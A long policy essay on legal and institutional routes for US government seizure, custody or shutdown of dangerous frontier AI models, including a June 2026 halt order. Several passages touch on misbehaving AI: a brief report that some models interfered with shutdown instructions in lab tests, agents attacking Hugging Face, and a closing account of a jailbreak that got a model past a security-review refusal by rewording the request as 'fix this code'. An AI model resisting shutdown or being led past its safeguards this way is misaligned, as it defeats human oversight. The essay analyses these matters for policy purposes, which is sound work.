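Jackson thought the steel seizure belonged in the last category, because Congress had passed laws for such situations and Truman had not followed them. A seizure of an AI developer could fall there too. The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president could answer that Congress was thinking about steel and trucks in 1953 and has never forbidden him to take over an AI system. That would put him in the zone of twilight, where he would need a serious emergency to justify the seizure.

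Justice Tom Clark, who also voted against Truman, accepted that a president has considerable power in a grave national emergency if Congress has not set a procedure. His opinion is probably the best precedent for a short takeover. If a model was shutting down hospitals and its developer refused to stop it, judges might well tolerate a few hours of government control. They would be much less likely to accept control that lasted for months after the danger had passed.

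A Cold War provision of the military draft law would come closer to authorising a takeover, although it has nothing to do with safety. It lets the president place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If the company refuses or fails to deliver, he can take over its plant and run it. A general-purpose model with millions of civilian users does not fit that description. The Communications Act lets the president control wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, but a court would have to read the law very broadly to apply it to an AI model, even one that people use over the internet.

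### Could the army do it?

In April 1944 American soldiers took over Montgomery Ward, a retailer that had defied a wartime labour order, and carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office. President Roosevelt based the seizure largely on a wartime labour law that has since expired.

The Posse Comitatus Act bars the armed forces from enforcing civilian law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. The best-known exception, the Insurrection Act, covers rebellion and violence that prevents enforcement of the law, not software failures. Another statute lets the military help the Justice Department in an emergency involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and could apply if someone was using a model to make one. In a more ordinary crisis, the military could lend civilian agencies equipment and experts but could not force its way into a data centre on its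 own authority.

The president's role as commander in chief would not remove these limits. Truman argued correctly that the army needed steel, but the Court held that this role did not give him the power to seize the country's steel mills. The same objection would apply to an argument that the army needs a particular AI model.

### What the owners would be paid

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation, normally the market value at the time, when it takes private property for public use. This also applies when the government takes control only temporarily. In 1943 the government took over Pewee Coal's mine for several months to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court later required the government to cover the losses caused by its wage increases.

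Taking a copy of the weights could also require payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government's use or disclosure of information it had promised to keep confidential can count as a taking. Weights are valuable largely because competitors don't have them, so a developer would have a strong claim if officials shared its model with another company, and a weaker one if they tested it in a sealed laboratory and then deleted the copy.

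Compensation could be enormous. OpenAI has been seeking investment at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. But a model so dangerous that no regulator would let anyone sell it might be worth very little on its own. The duty to pay would not usually stop a seizure, because the owner can sue for the money afterwards.

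Switching a model off would cost the government much less than keeping it for use. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused compensation for oil depots that the US Army had blown up in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. In 1928 it let Virginia cut down cedar trees that carried a disease deadly to apple orchards, without paying for them. The government could cite both cases to defend a shutdown that prevented an imminent attack, but they wouldn't help much if it kept the model and used it.

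### Shares and nationalisation

The Trump administration has used share purchases much more than any other form of ownership. By December 2026 the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is in the chipmaker Intel, where the government invested $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and got no board seat. Analysts say many of these deals rest on untested legal authority, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Congress approved the 2008 bank bailouts but did not vote on this portfolio.

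The US government may also take stakes in AI developers. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic had not held such talks as of July, a source told Reuters. When TIME asked Trump about taking stakes in the two companies, he said "I might", but he flatly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

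A 5% stake would not let officials stop a model, and it would give the government a financial reason to keep a profitable one running. A "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions, would be more useful. The government got one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of approving a Japanese takeover, and can use it to block the company from moving its headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto a model's release, but the company would have to agree to it.

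If a developer is listed on a stock exchange, the government could also buy its shares like any other investor. Trump said in November that he would have "loved" a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but was worried about accusations of insider trading. The worry would be stronger with an AI developer if officials test its unreleased models, because they would see secret safety results before other investors do.

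Full nationalisation is legally the clearest option. Congress can authorise it under its powers over commerce and defence, provided the government compensates the owners. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law passed the year before. Congress then guaranteed payments to the owners, and the government returned the railways in March 1920. If a law named a single AI developer, the company could challenge it as a bill of attainder, a legislative punishment that the Constitution forbids. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, made that argument after Congress banned its software from federal computers, but the D.C. Circuit rejected it in 2018 because it found that the ban's purpose was security.

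Legislatures can grant such powers quickly. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, Britain's Parliament passed a law letting ministers direct the running of British Steel, whose Chinese owner was about to close its blast furnaces. The owner kept its shares. Britain also has a standing emergency law that lets ministers make regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. These regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The United States has no law as broad, and a British order would have little effect on servers there.

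### Bank receivership as a working model

American regulators already take over private companies without using the military. When a bank is failing, its regulator closes it and usually appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The FDIC takes control of the bank's assets and replaces its directors. It can sell the bank at once or run it through a "bridge bank" until it finds a buyer. Depositors keep access to their insured money, while shareholders usually lose their whole investment.

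Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023. By Monday the FDIC had opened a bridge bank with a new chief executive, and customers could use all their money. First Citizens Bank bought most of the business two weeks later. The FDIC had also offered staff 45 days of work at one and a half times their normal pay, because the bank would have been hard to run without them.

Courts accept this system partly because governments have long regulated banking. The Supreme Court cited that history in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), when it upheld regulators' power to take over a savings association before holding a hearing. Owners rarely win compensation, because they entered the business knowing that regulators could take control. AI developers have not accepted that condition. A licensing law could impose it, and a takeover under that law would be much easier to defend in court than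 one a president improvised in a crisis.

An AI version of bank receivership would need a clear trigger. A bank becomes "critically undercapitalised" when its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, and regulators then normally have 90 days to appoint a receiver or a conservator. No comparable number exists for loss of control of an AI system, so the law could instead require two findings. The first would be that the developer had disobeyed a valid halt order or could not carry it out, since taking over a company that is already obeying the order would add little. The second would be that an independent tester had confirmed the danger.

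The receiver would also need to know how to run the company. Large banks write "living wills", which explain how to wind them up without disrupting everyone else. A developer's plan could list who controls access to the weights, which cloud providers run each model, and which hospitals or utilities depend on it. The receiver could then stop the dangerous model and keep older ones online. Cloud providers would have to keep serving the company during the takeover, much as bank law stops most suppliers from cancelling a contract just because the bank has entered receivership. The computing power would also need funding, perhaps from a levy on large developers like the one on banks that funds deposit insurance.

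Keeping employees would be harder, because the government cannot force them to stay. Higher pay might keep some of them for a few weeks, but an AI developer depends on a small number of researchers whom rivals would hire immediately. The receiver should therefore have its own engineers who have already practised a shutdown with each developer. Otherwise it might have legal control of the company but still need the people it had just removed to explain how to switch off the model.

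Returning an AI developer to private hands would also differ from returning a failed bank. A failed bank usually has little left for its owners, whereas a developer with one dangerous model might be solvent and extremely valuable. A conservatorship, in which regulators run a company to restore it, would suit this case better than a receivership. But conservatorships can last for many years. Regulators put the giant mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship in September 2008, and both were still there 17 years later. An AI law would need a deadline, a test for handing the company back, and a ban on the government keeping copies of the weights or passing them to the military in the meantime.

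## Should the state or the military hold a dangerous system?

Even if Congress made a takeover lawful, officials would still have to decide what to do with the model. They could take custody of it, which means locking the weights away and allowing no use except occasional tests on an isolated computer to find out what went wrong. Or they could operate it under government management, which would continue the use that caused the alarm.

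Most advocates of state control want the state to operate the system. They often have good reasons to distrust AI companies, but they say much less about why the state would do better.

### Public ownership

In October 2026, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that the state should take over the AI companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave in the hands of "oligarchs". His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), adds that the owners should get no compensation, because control of the technology is "a sovereignty question".

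Ackerman argues that AI is dangerous by citing an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of it killing everyone within a decade above 10%. One researcher's guess is weak evidence, and this summer's break-ins are better because they show that models can already attack real organisations. But we can't work out who should own a technology just from how dangerous it is.

Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, compares AI to nuclear weapons in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* But two private companies, in Virginia and Tennessee, hold weapons-grade uranium to make fuel for the US Navy's reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses them and stages mock attacks to test their guards. A frontier model is more like that uranium than a finished bomb, because it has legitimate uses and someone could also turn it into a weapon.

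Ackerman next argues that the owners are untrustworthy. He points out that OpenAI's board once briefly fired Sam Altman for not being candid. He also criticizes a bill drafted by Anthropic, which he says would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He treats this threshold as permission to harm fewer people, which is unfair because ordinary negligence law would still apply. But the warnings OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack show that companies need outside control, which a licence could provide without a change of owner.

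The last premise, that the government would be a better owner, is the weakest. Ackerman worries that AI is becoming embedded in the "Security State". Yet in an earlier essay, Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, the military would have "operational control" of the data centres. He would presumably reply that he wants a socialist government to give the orders. But the power to seize AI companies would outlast that government, and the next president might share none of its aims.

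Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, make a more modest proposal. If the companies fail financially, Congress would turn their research teams into national laboratories and run their data centres like public utilities. Anthropic's successful share sale in November makes its failure look less likely for now. Bankruptcy would still be a safety problem, because a company needs paid staff to guard its model weights. Schneier and Sanders would also cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let unhappy ones leave. That would save money, but the government could lose the people who best understand a model's faults.

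Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, as he argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking, half the company would be worth $700 billion. A halt order that cut its value by a tenth would then cost the government $70 billion. The government already knows how large such gains and losses can be. Its stake in Intel had grown from about $10 billion to $50 billion by June, according to Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*

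An essay on Schneier's website, *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, warns that public ownership would encourage the government to loosen regulations and suppress competition. Kalash suggests a small stake without voting rights, and a summary of his article adds that a separate fund with no influence over regulators should hold it. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but a shareholder without votes can't stop a dangerous model.

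### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some form of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might keep their private owners and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

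By December 2026 the prediction had partly come true. Officials had taken two models offline, discussed buying shares and set up a task force. But they had not merged any companies, and Trump had rejected nationalisation. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, even Altman has said it "might be better" if the government built human-level AI, though he thought this unlikely.

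Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, but he also argues that a government project is the only sane option. One of his reasons is that competing companies may not dare to slow down for safety. A government in charge of all of them could delay a training run without giving an American rival the lead. That is an advantage, but limiting how fast every developer can proceed would have the same effect. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow in a crisis that changes every week, though emergency orders can be fast. He also admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, noting that the first federal committee on uranium gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 and that in 1941 it ignored a British report on the atomic bomb for months.

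His other main reason is that no chief executive should command what may become the world's most powerful weapon. He argues that American courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements at AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

This is the best part of his case, but he weakens it in a footnote, where he says that a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help because AI would already have replaced most of them. A president could do the same if AI had replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, believes that whoever controls superintelligent AI would in effect control the country, and that nationalisation would shift that power to the presidency, "and then you have to worry about that too", as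 Burg and Jekielek reported. Kokotajlo would instead make the largest companies slow down and spend more of their resources on customers and medical research.

No model gave its owner that kind of power in 2026, so neither man's argument is a strong reason to seize one now. Kokotajlo's warning matters more for designing a permanent law, because officials could still use that law when models are far stronger.

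### Can only a state protect the weights?

The security argument for state control depends on three claims: that foreign spies can defeat a private company's defences, that a government could stop them, and that it could do so only by holding the weights itself.

The first step is plausible. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI developer. Outsiders can't check that claim, but *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025) describes how spies might do it. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, says that an unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging service, would let China read most of what AI researchers tell each other. China could also pressure Chinese researchers who have relatives in China. Reading messages is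 easier than copying a system's weights, and it could help a thief work out how to get the weights.

The government's own record makes the second step doubtful. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the US Army's highly secret atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), and North Korean hackers used one of them in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. That theft is a close precedent for losing a model that is good at hacking. Hendrycks thinks security strong enough to stop a superpower would take many years to build and make the project less competitive. *America's Superintelligence Project* accepts that securing a national project would not be easy.

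The third step is wrong because the government can help protect a system without owning it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports a finding by RAND, a research institute, that companies may be unable to stop determined states without government assistance. The government could vet a developer's staff, warn the company about spies, test its defences and guard its buildings while the company kept the model's weights. It already does much of this for companies that build fighter jets.

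State custody makes sense when that help isn't enough. If a developer couldn't get thieves out of its network, the government could move the weights to an offline vault and have the company delete its own copies. This would work only if the thieves hadn't already copied the weights.

### What the government might do with a model

Adam Thierer's objections to state control, written for the R Street Institute, mostly concern permanent ownership. He thinks officials would favour well-connected companies and preserve existing methods. He cites studies by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that found political interference, patronage and weak accountability in state-owned companies. These are good reasons not to nationalise an industry, but weak objections to locking up one model for a few weeks, since its competitors would keep operating.

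His concern about free speech also depends on what the government does with the model. If the government ran a popular chatbot, it could decide which political questions the chatbot answers and how. It would not have that control if it held the model without running it. Taking a popular model away could still be censorship, so the developer would need a quick way to challenge the seizure in court.

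Thierer's most useful example is the government's special share in U.S. Steel. The government obtained the share on national security grounds, then used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Protecting those jobs may have been popular, but it shows how easily officials can use a power for a purpose other than the one that justified it.

The military has a more direct reason to keep using a model it has taken. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who complained in March that his department depended on a provider that "wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". Taking the model would end that dependence. Even when it blacklisted Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted on a transition of up to six months, and it could insist on a similar transition after a safety failure, especially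 during a war. Officers could sincerely believe that losing the model was more dangerous than running it.

A written promise to stop would therefore not be enough. The law should bar the body that holds the weights from using the model for its own work, and outsiders should be able to inspect that body's computers. If the government did run a model, it would need restraints like those it demands from companies. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a government project is a good idea, proposes capability limits that would trigger a pause if crossed, and a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to block training runs. Under this proposal, technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and staff could raise warnings through protected channels that bypass their managers.

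Governments can build fast channels for warnings when they want to. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an American warning system set up in 1959 that, in its first year, cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast channel would solve only part of the problem, since OpenAI's staff had warnings in June and misjudged them.

### How rival states might respond

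If a government kept a seized model running and tried to improve it, other countries might see this as a bid for military dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would have reason to sabotage such a project, because its owners could either lose control of the AI, which could endanger every country, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else.

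If a major power tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals could secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack or bomb a data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of such attacks to discourage every major power from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make this standoff less dangerous, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities, let each other see what happens inside them and say clearly which actions would provoke which response.

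The paper claims that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Hendrycks was more cautious in his interview, saying he was describing where the world might be later and that China was not currently discussing such a strategy. The paper's historical examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack it.

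*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that strong defences could make this kind of deterrence dangerously unstable. If cyberattacks and other sabotage no longer worked, rivals could threaten the project only with missiles. A secret military site with excellent security might therefore protect the weights from theft but make a missile attack more likely.

Custody would give rivals less reason to attack, as long as they believed that the model was off. The government could invite allied inspectors to confirm that it was, which would be easier at a civilian site than on a military base. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a project in which the United States and its allies would operate AI together. It argues that such a project would be more secure than a company's but less secure than a national one, which could concentrate power and undermine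 democracy. Nobody has built any of these projects at the scale the paper discusses, so this ranking is a judgement.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The US Army ran the project that built the atomic bomb. After the war, the War Department supported a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the commission in charge of nuclear technology, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a commission of five civilians whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. On January 1, 1947, the commission took over the Army's laboratories, factories and bombs. The armed forces kept a liaison committee that could object to the commission's decisions.

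The Act is good evidence that a government can put its most dangerous technology under civilian control without losing the people who understand it. Contractors kept running the main sites, and the work continued through the early Cold War.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put American nuclear weapons in civilian custody, but it is poor evidence that civilians will use a technology less. The United States had about a dozen nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 18,000 in 1960. Civilian custody also did not last. In 1948 President Truman refused to hand the weapons to the military, but he began to transfer some parts in 1951, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. The Act allowed this because it let the president order transfers. A law on AI custody should require a new vote in Congress before the military could have the model.

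The commission also regulated its own work, with bad results. In December 1949, its plant at Hanford, in Washington state, secretly released a large amount of radioactive iodine into the air in an experiment meant to help the Air Force detect Soviet plants. People living nearby did not learn about it until 1986. Congress split the commission in 1974, partly because the same body was promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. An AI agency that ran models and judged their safety would have the same problem.

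The comparison with AI has limits. The government had built the bomb itself, so it did not have to take it from an unwilling company. Nuclear power had no customers in 1946, and private companies could not own reactors until 1954. A similar state monopoly on advanced AI would take a product away from people who already rely on it.

### The Fort Detrick suspension

In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency, stopped an Army laboratory from working with dangerous pathogens. The laboratory, the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studied diseases including Ebola and plague. A flood in 2018 had damaged the steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's wastewater. When the CDC inspected the replacement system, it found leaks, mechanical faults and staff who were not following safety procedures. Officials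 reported no danger to the public and no sign that any pathogen had left the laboratory.

The CDC could act because federal law requires laboratories, including the military's, to register before they handle certain pathogens. It only had to show, as with any licence, that the laboratory had failed to meet the CDC's standards. The CDC allowed some work to resume in November 2019, and the laboratory was fully operational by the end of March 2020.

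The Fort Detrick case shows that a civilian regulator can halt a military body for about eight months if the law clearly covers that body and the regulator can inspect it. It doesn't show that the regulator could stop a weapon that troops were using in a war. The president could overrule most agencies then, or agency heads could decide not to try. The case also shows how secrecy can weaken oversight, because the CDC cited national security when it declined to release details of its decision.

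The pathogen rules are also a good model for custody. When the government suspends a laboratory's registration, the laboratory must immediately stop using the pathogens, secure them against theft or release, and follow official instructions on what to do with them. Regulators could apply the same rule to model weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only companies, so the Pentagon could run a seized model without following the act's rules. Congress should make government operators follow the same safety rules as private ones.

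### Choosing an institution

The table compares what each kind of American institution would bring to the job.

| | Civilian regulator | Security agency | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Can test AI models, but has few experts | Expert at hacking and computer defence | Has cyber specialists and experience using AI in operations |
| Secure facilities | Few of its own, but could use a national laboratory | Secure networks and vetted staff | Guarded bases and secure data centres |
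| Speed | Slow by default, but fast with emergency powers | Fast when it already has intelligence on the threat | Fast to move guards and equipment, but needs legal authority at home |
| Secrecy | Publishes most of its reasons | Hides its evidence and often its actions | Hides its operations and the systems it uses |
| Accountability | Courts, Congress and the public can examine its decisions | Mostly answers to closed committees and officials with clearances | Answers to the president and Congress, and judges often defer to it |
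| Conflict of interest | Small, unless it also promotes or owns the industry | May want the model for spying | May want the model for war |

The military's clearest advantage is physical protection. But the weights fit on a small number of disks, so soldiers could guard them in a civilian building, or the government could use one that already has armed guards. A guarded site also needs careful staff. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been mistakenly sending out live anthrax for about a decade.

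Security agencies have the best hackers, but they also benefit from keeping software flaws secret. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft's software for more than five years before telling the company, and a tool it built on that flaw was stolen. Such an agency would be very tempted to use a model that finds hundreds of these flaws. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, so giving it the model's weights would not really keep them from the military.

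A civilian regulator has the fewest reasons to use the model, but it would need better facilities and more experts. Its independence is also fragile. In 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members serve fixed terms, without giving a public reason.

The best arrangement would therefore divide the work. A civilian regulator would decide whether to take the weights, and a judge would review its decision within days. One of the Energy Department's national laboratories could store the weights, since these laboratories already protect nuclear weapons designs. The NSA could help keep spies out without getting a copy. The Energy Department has AI projects of its own, so the laboratory should hold only an encrypted copy, and unlocking it should require separate keys from the regulator and the court.

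The state should rarely take custody of a dangerous AI system. Usually the developer can keep the model's weights under a halt order, which avoids the risk of moving them. The state should take them only if the developer can't protect them, has gone bankrupt or has disobeyed a valid order. Custody wouldn't stop the developer from training a similar model, because its researchers would still know how. The regulator would need a separate order to prevent that.

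## Does a halt order reach every copy, and what else does it switch off?

Locking up one copy of a model achieves little if other copies are still running, and the same is true of a halt order that misses some copies. The June order took two models offline worldwide in one evening because every copy that customers could use was on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. It would not have stopped copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

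### From the developer to the user

People reach a hosted model through the developer's website, a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), or a product that another company has built on the model.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. By 8:50 pm Anthropic had announced the suspension on its status page, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 pm AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", as Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) recorded. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable in Copilot, its programming assistant, the same day. At 4:25 the next morning Netlify, a web hosting company that relays customers' requests to AI models, warned that requests to Fable were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident*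 (2026).

These are announcement times, so the models may have gone offline earlier. A developer can stop answering requests within minutes, but Anthropic had to ask AWS to cut off its customers' access to the models. An agency that needs a halt within the hour should therefore send its order to the developer and the cloud providers at the same time.

A halt affects businesses that build on the model whether or not they cooperate, because their products stop working when the model does. They may not know how much they rely on it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents, which send requests without anyone logging in.

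An agent stops soon after its model does, because it needs the model to choose each step. But programs it has already started can keep running, and it may leave a job half done. For example, an agent moving a clinic's records to a new database might leave them split between the old database and the new one. Giving agents that are doing ordinary work a few minutes to finish or save their progress would prevent much of this damage, but an agent that is attacking someone should be stopped immediately.

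Halting the model also doesn't repair the systems an agent has broken into. After the July attack, Hugging Face had to fix the flaws the agents had used, rebuild the affected machines and replace stolen passwords and keys, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attackers' control software could move itself between public internet services, so some of it might have remained after OpenAI stopped the agents.

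Internal use takes longer to halt than public access. A developer can quickly block employees' accounts and immediately stop a training run, losing only the work since the last saved version. But it may also have copies of the weights in several research clusters and backups, as well as experimental versions adapted by its teams. Without an up-to-date list of all of these, neither the developer nor an inspector can be sure the halt is complete.

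A halt order sent to the developer could also miss copies on military networks. The Pentagon has backed away from claiming that Anthropic can access Claude after deployment, so the Pentagon would presumably have to halt its own copy.

Some models have interfered with shutdown instructions in laboratory tests, but no hosted model is publicly known to have prevented its developer from switching it off.

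### Open, stolen and foreign models

In the 1990s the US government investigated the creator of PGP, an encryption program, for exporting munitions. By then the program had spread around the world. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models*, another law firm's analysis, gives two differences between PGP and today's frontier models: developers keep the models on servers they control, and running one usually requires data-centre hardware.

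Neither difference helps much with open-weight models, because the weights are public and some capable models can run without a data centre. One commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure said that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's desktop AI computers, could run GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Another wondered whether it would take a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips. Neither comment is good evidence, but a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford even the server.

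Officials could try to make American websites stop offering the download and American cloud companies stop running the model for customers. Export law would be a poor basis for this because it exempts widely disseminated software, so Congress would probably have to create a new power. The EU could order a model off its market under the AI Act. Legitimate businesses would mostly comply with either order, but criminals could keep using the copies they already had. Italy's 2025 order against DeepSeek had a similar limit, since it covered the company's chatbot but left the weights available to download.

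If someone steals the weights of a hosted model, the authorities' options depend on where the thief runs them. If the thief rents servers in the United States or an allied country, police could get a court order and the cloud provider could close the account, once they had identified it. American regulators have no power over a government data centre in China or Russia, so the president would be left with diplomacy, sanctions or a cyberattack on the thief's computers.

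A foreign developer answers mainly to its own government. China's regulators could suspend a Chinese company's public service, and other countries could bar its products or deny it their technology. Denying technology is slow and may not work. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its export blacklist, but the company later released GLM-5.2.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, predicted in June that many foreign and open-weight systems would match Fable and Mythos "within months", in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She was campaigning against the order, but if her forecast is even roughly right, halting an American model only delays access to a dangerous ability. The delay can still help if people use it to fix vulnerable software.

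### Cloud and chip suppliers

If a developer defies an order or loses control of its systems, the government could go to the companies that supply the developer's computing power. AWS showed in June that a cloud provider can cut off two models and leave the rest running, at least when it sells access to the models itself. When a developer only rents servers, the provider may not know which servers run which model. Switching off all of the developer's servers could also take down an older, safe model that hospitals use.

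Cloud providers are not always independent of the developer. Google runs Gemini in its own data centres, so officials would have no outside supplier to turn to. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and was the source of the June jailbreak report. Cloud providers can carry out a halt, but officials shouldn't rely on them to judge whether one is needed.

California's November report recommends that developers plan shutdowns with their cloud providers, according to Al Bayan. The report acknowledges that a model already running on independent servers is difficult to disable.

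Providers could do more about thieves and banned foreign users if they knew who their customers were. R Street Institute points out that the rules requiring banks to check their customers' identities do not apply to AI companies, and that users can easily disguise their location. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. That would catch careless users, but a foreign intelligence service could rent servers through a front company.

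Chip suppliers have less immediate control. A government can block future sales, which limits what a developer can train next year, but the chips already in the developer's data centres keep working. Some researchers have proposed chips that need a regularly renewed digital licence to keep working. Withholding the licence could, in principle, halt a data centre in a country where American officials have no authority. But replacing existing chips would take years, and owners would have a strong reason to bypass the licensing requirement. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said in 2025 that its products have no kill switches and shouldn't have them.

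Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He wants governments to prepare much more broadly, and told Canadian members of Parliament that they should build an "off-switch", according to openparliament.ca. He means the technical, institutional and legal ability to restrict advanced AI if governments ever decide to, and he says it would not have to shut down all AI development. His group has also drafted an international agreement that the off-switch would help enforce.

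Few governments are ready to sign that agreement. But people who reject Bourgon's goal could still support some of the preparation, because officials can't halt even one model without knowing where its copies are and who can switch them off. Developers and cloud providers could list those copies and rehearse a shutdown now. A rehearsal would also show which customers need a replacement.

### What users lost in June

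Fable had been out for only three days when it became unavailable, so few people depended on it. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that British hospitals "were piloting it", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* went further, claiming that hospitals and financial firms had integrated Fable into their workflows. Carns's account is more plausible, since a hospital would struggle to make a new model part of routine care in three days.

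Losing a model after a year of use would be much worse. Staff might no longer have time to do the work by hand, and a hospital that had tested its system with only one model couldn't safely swap in another. We therefore can't infer much from the June suspension about how a halt could harm patients.

Programmers had an easier time because Anthropic's older models stayed online. GitHub's customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or two smaller models. A developer who wrote about the shutdown in *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5* moved to Opus 4.8 and reported that no projects stalled. (The developer claims to have used Fable for six days, which is impossible given its release date, but the account of the switch is believable.)

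A user who falls back to an earlier model loses only what the newer one did better. In GitHub's own tests, Fable had done equivalent programming work in fewer steps than earlier Opus models. That suggests many programmers lost some speed but could still do their jobs. Legion claimed in its lawsuit that it was falling behind competitors, but any competitor that used Fable had lost access to it too.

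Switching to an older model works best when customers have already tested their work on it. Prompts that suit one model may give poor results on another, and software that expects answers in a certain format may break. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, concludes that nothing critical should depend on a single tool or model. Officials could help by requiring the developer to keep the previous model available during a halt, if that model is safe.

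An older model from the same developer won't help if the whole company has to stop operating, for example because thieves have got into its network. Hospitals and other essential services should therefore have a second supplier ready. They would have to pay for it even when they don't need it, as with a backup generator.

### What cyber defenders lost

Security teams complained the loudest. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and 126 people signed it, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that they said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Stamos thought this especially foolish because Chinese open-weight models were not far behind Fable at analysing flaws.

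Moussouris, who had read the Amazon research, explained why the jailbreak was hard to separate from defensive work. The researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review it for security issues but agreed when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She argued that defenders do the same thing every day, because they need to find a flaw, fix it and check the fix.

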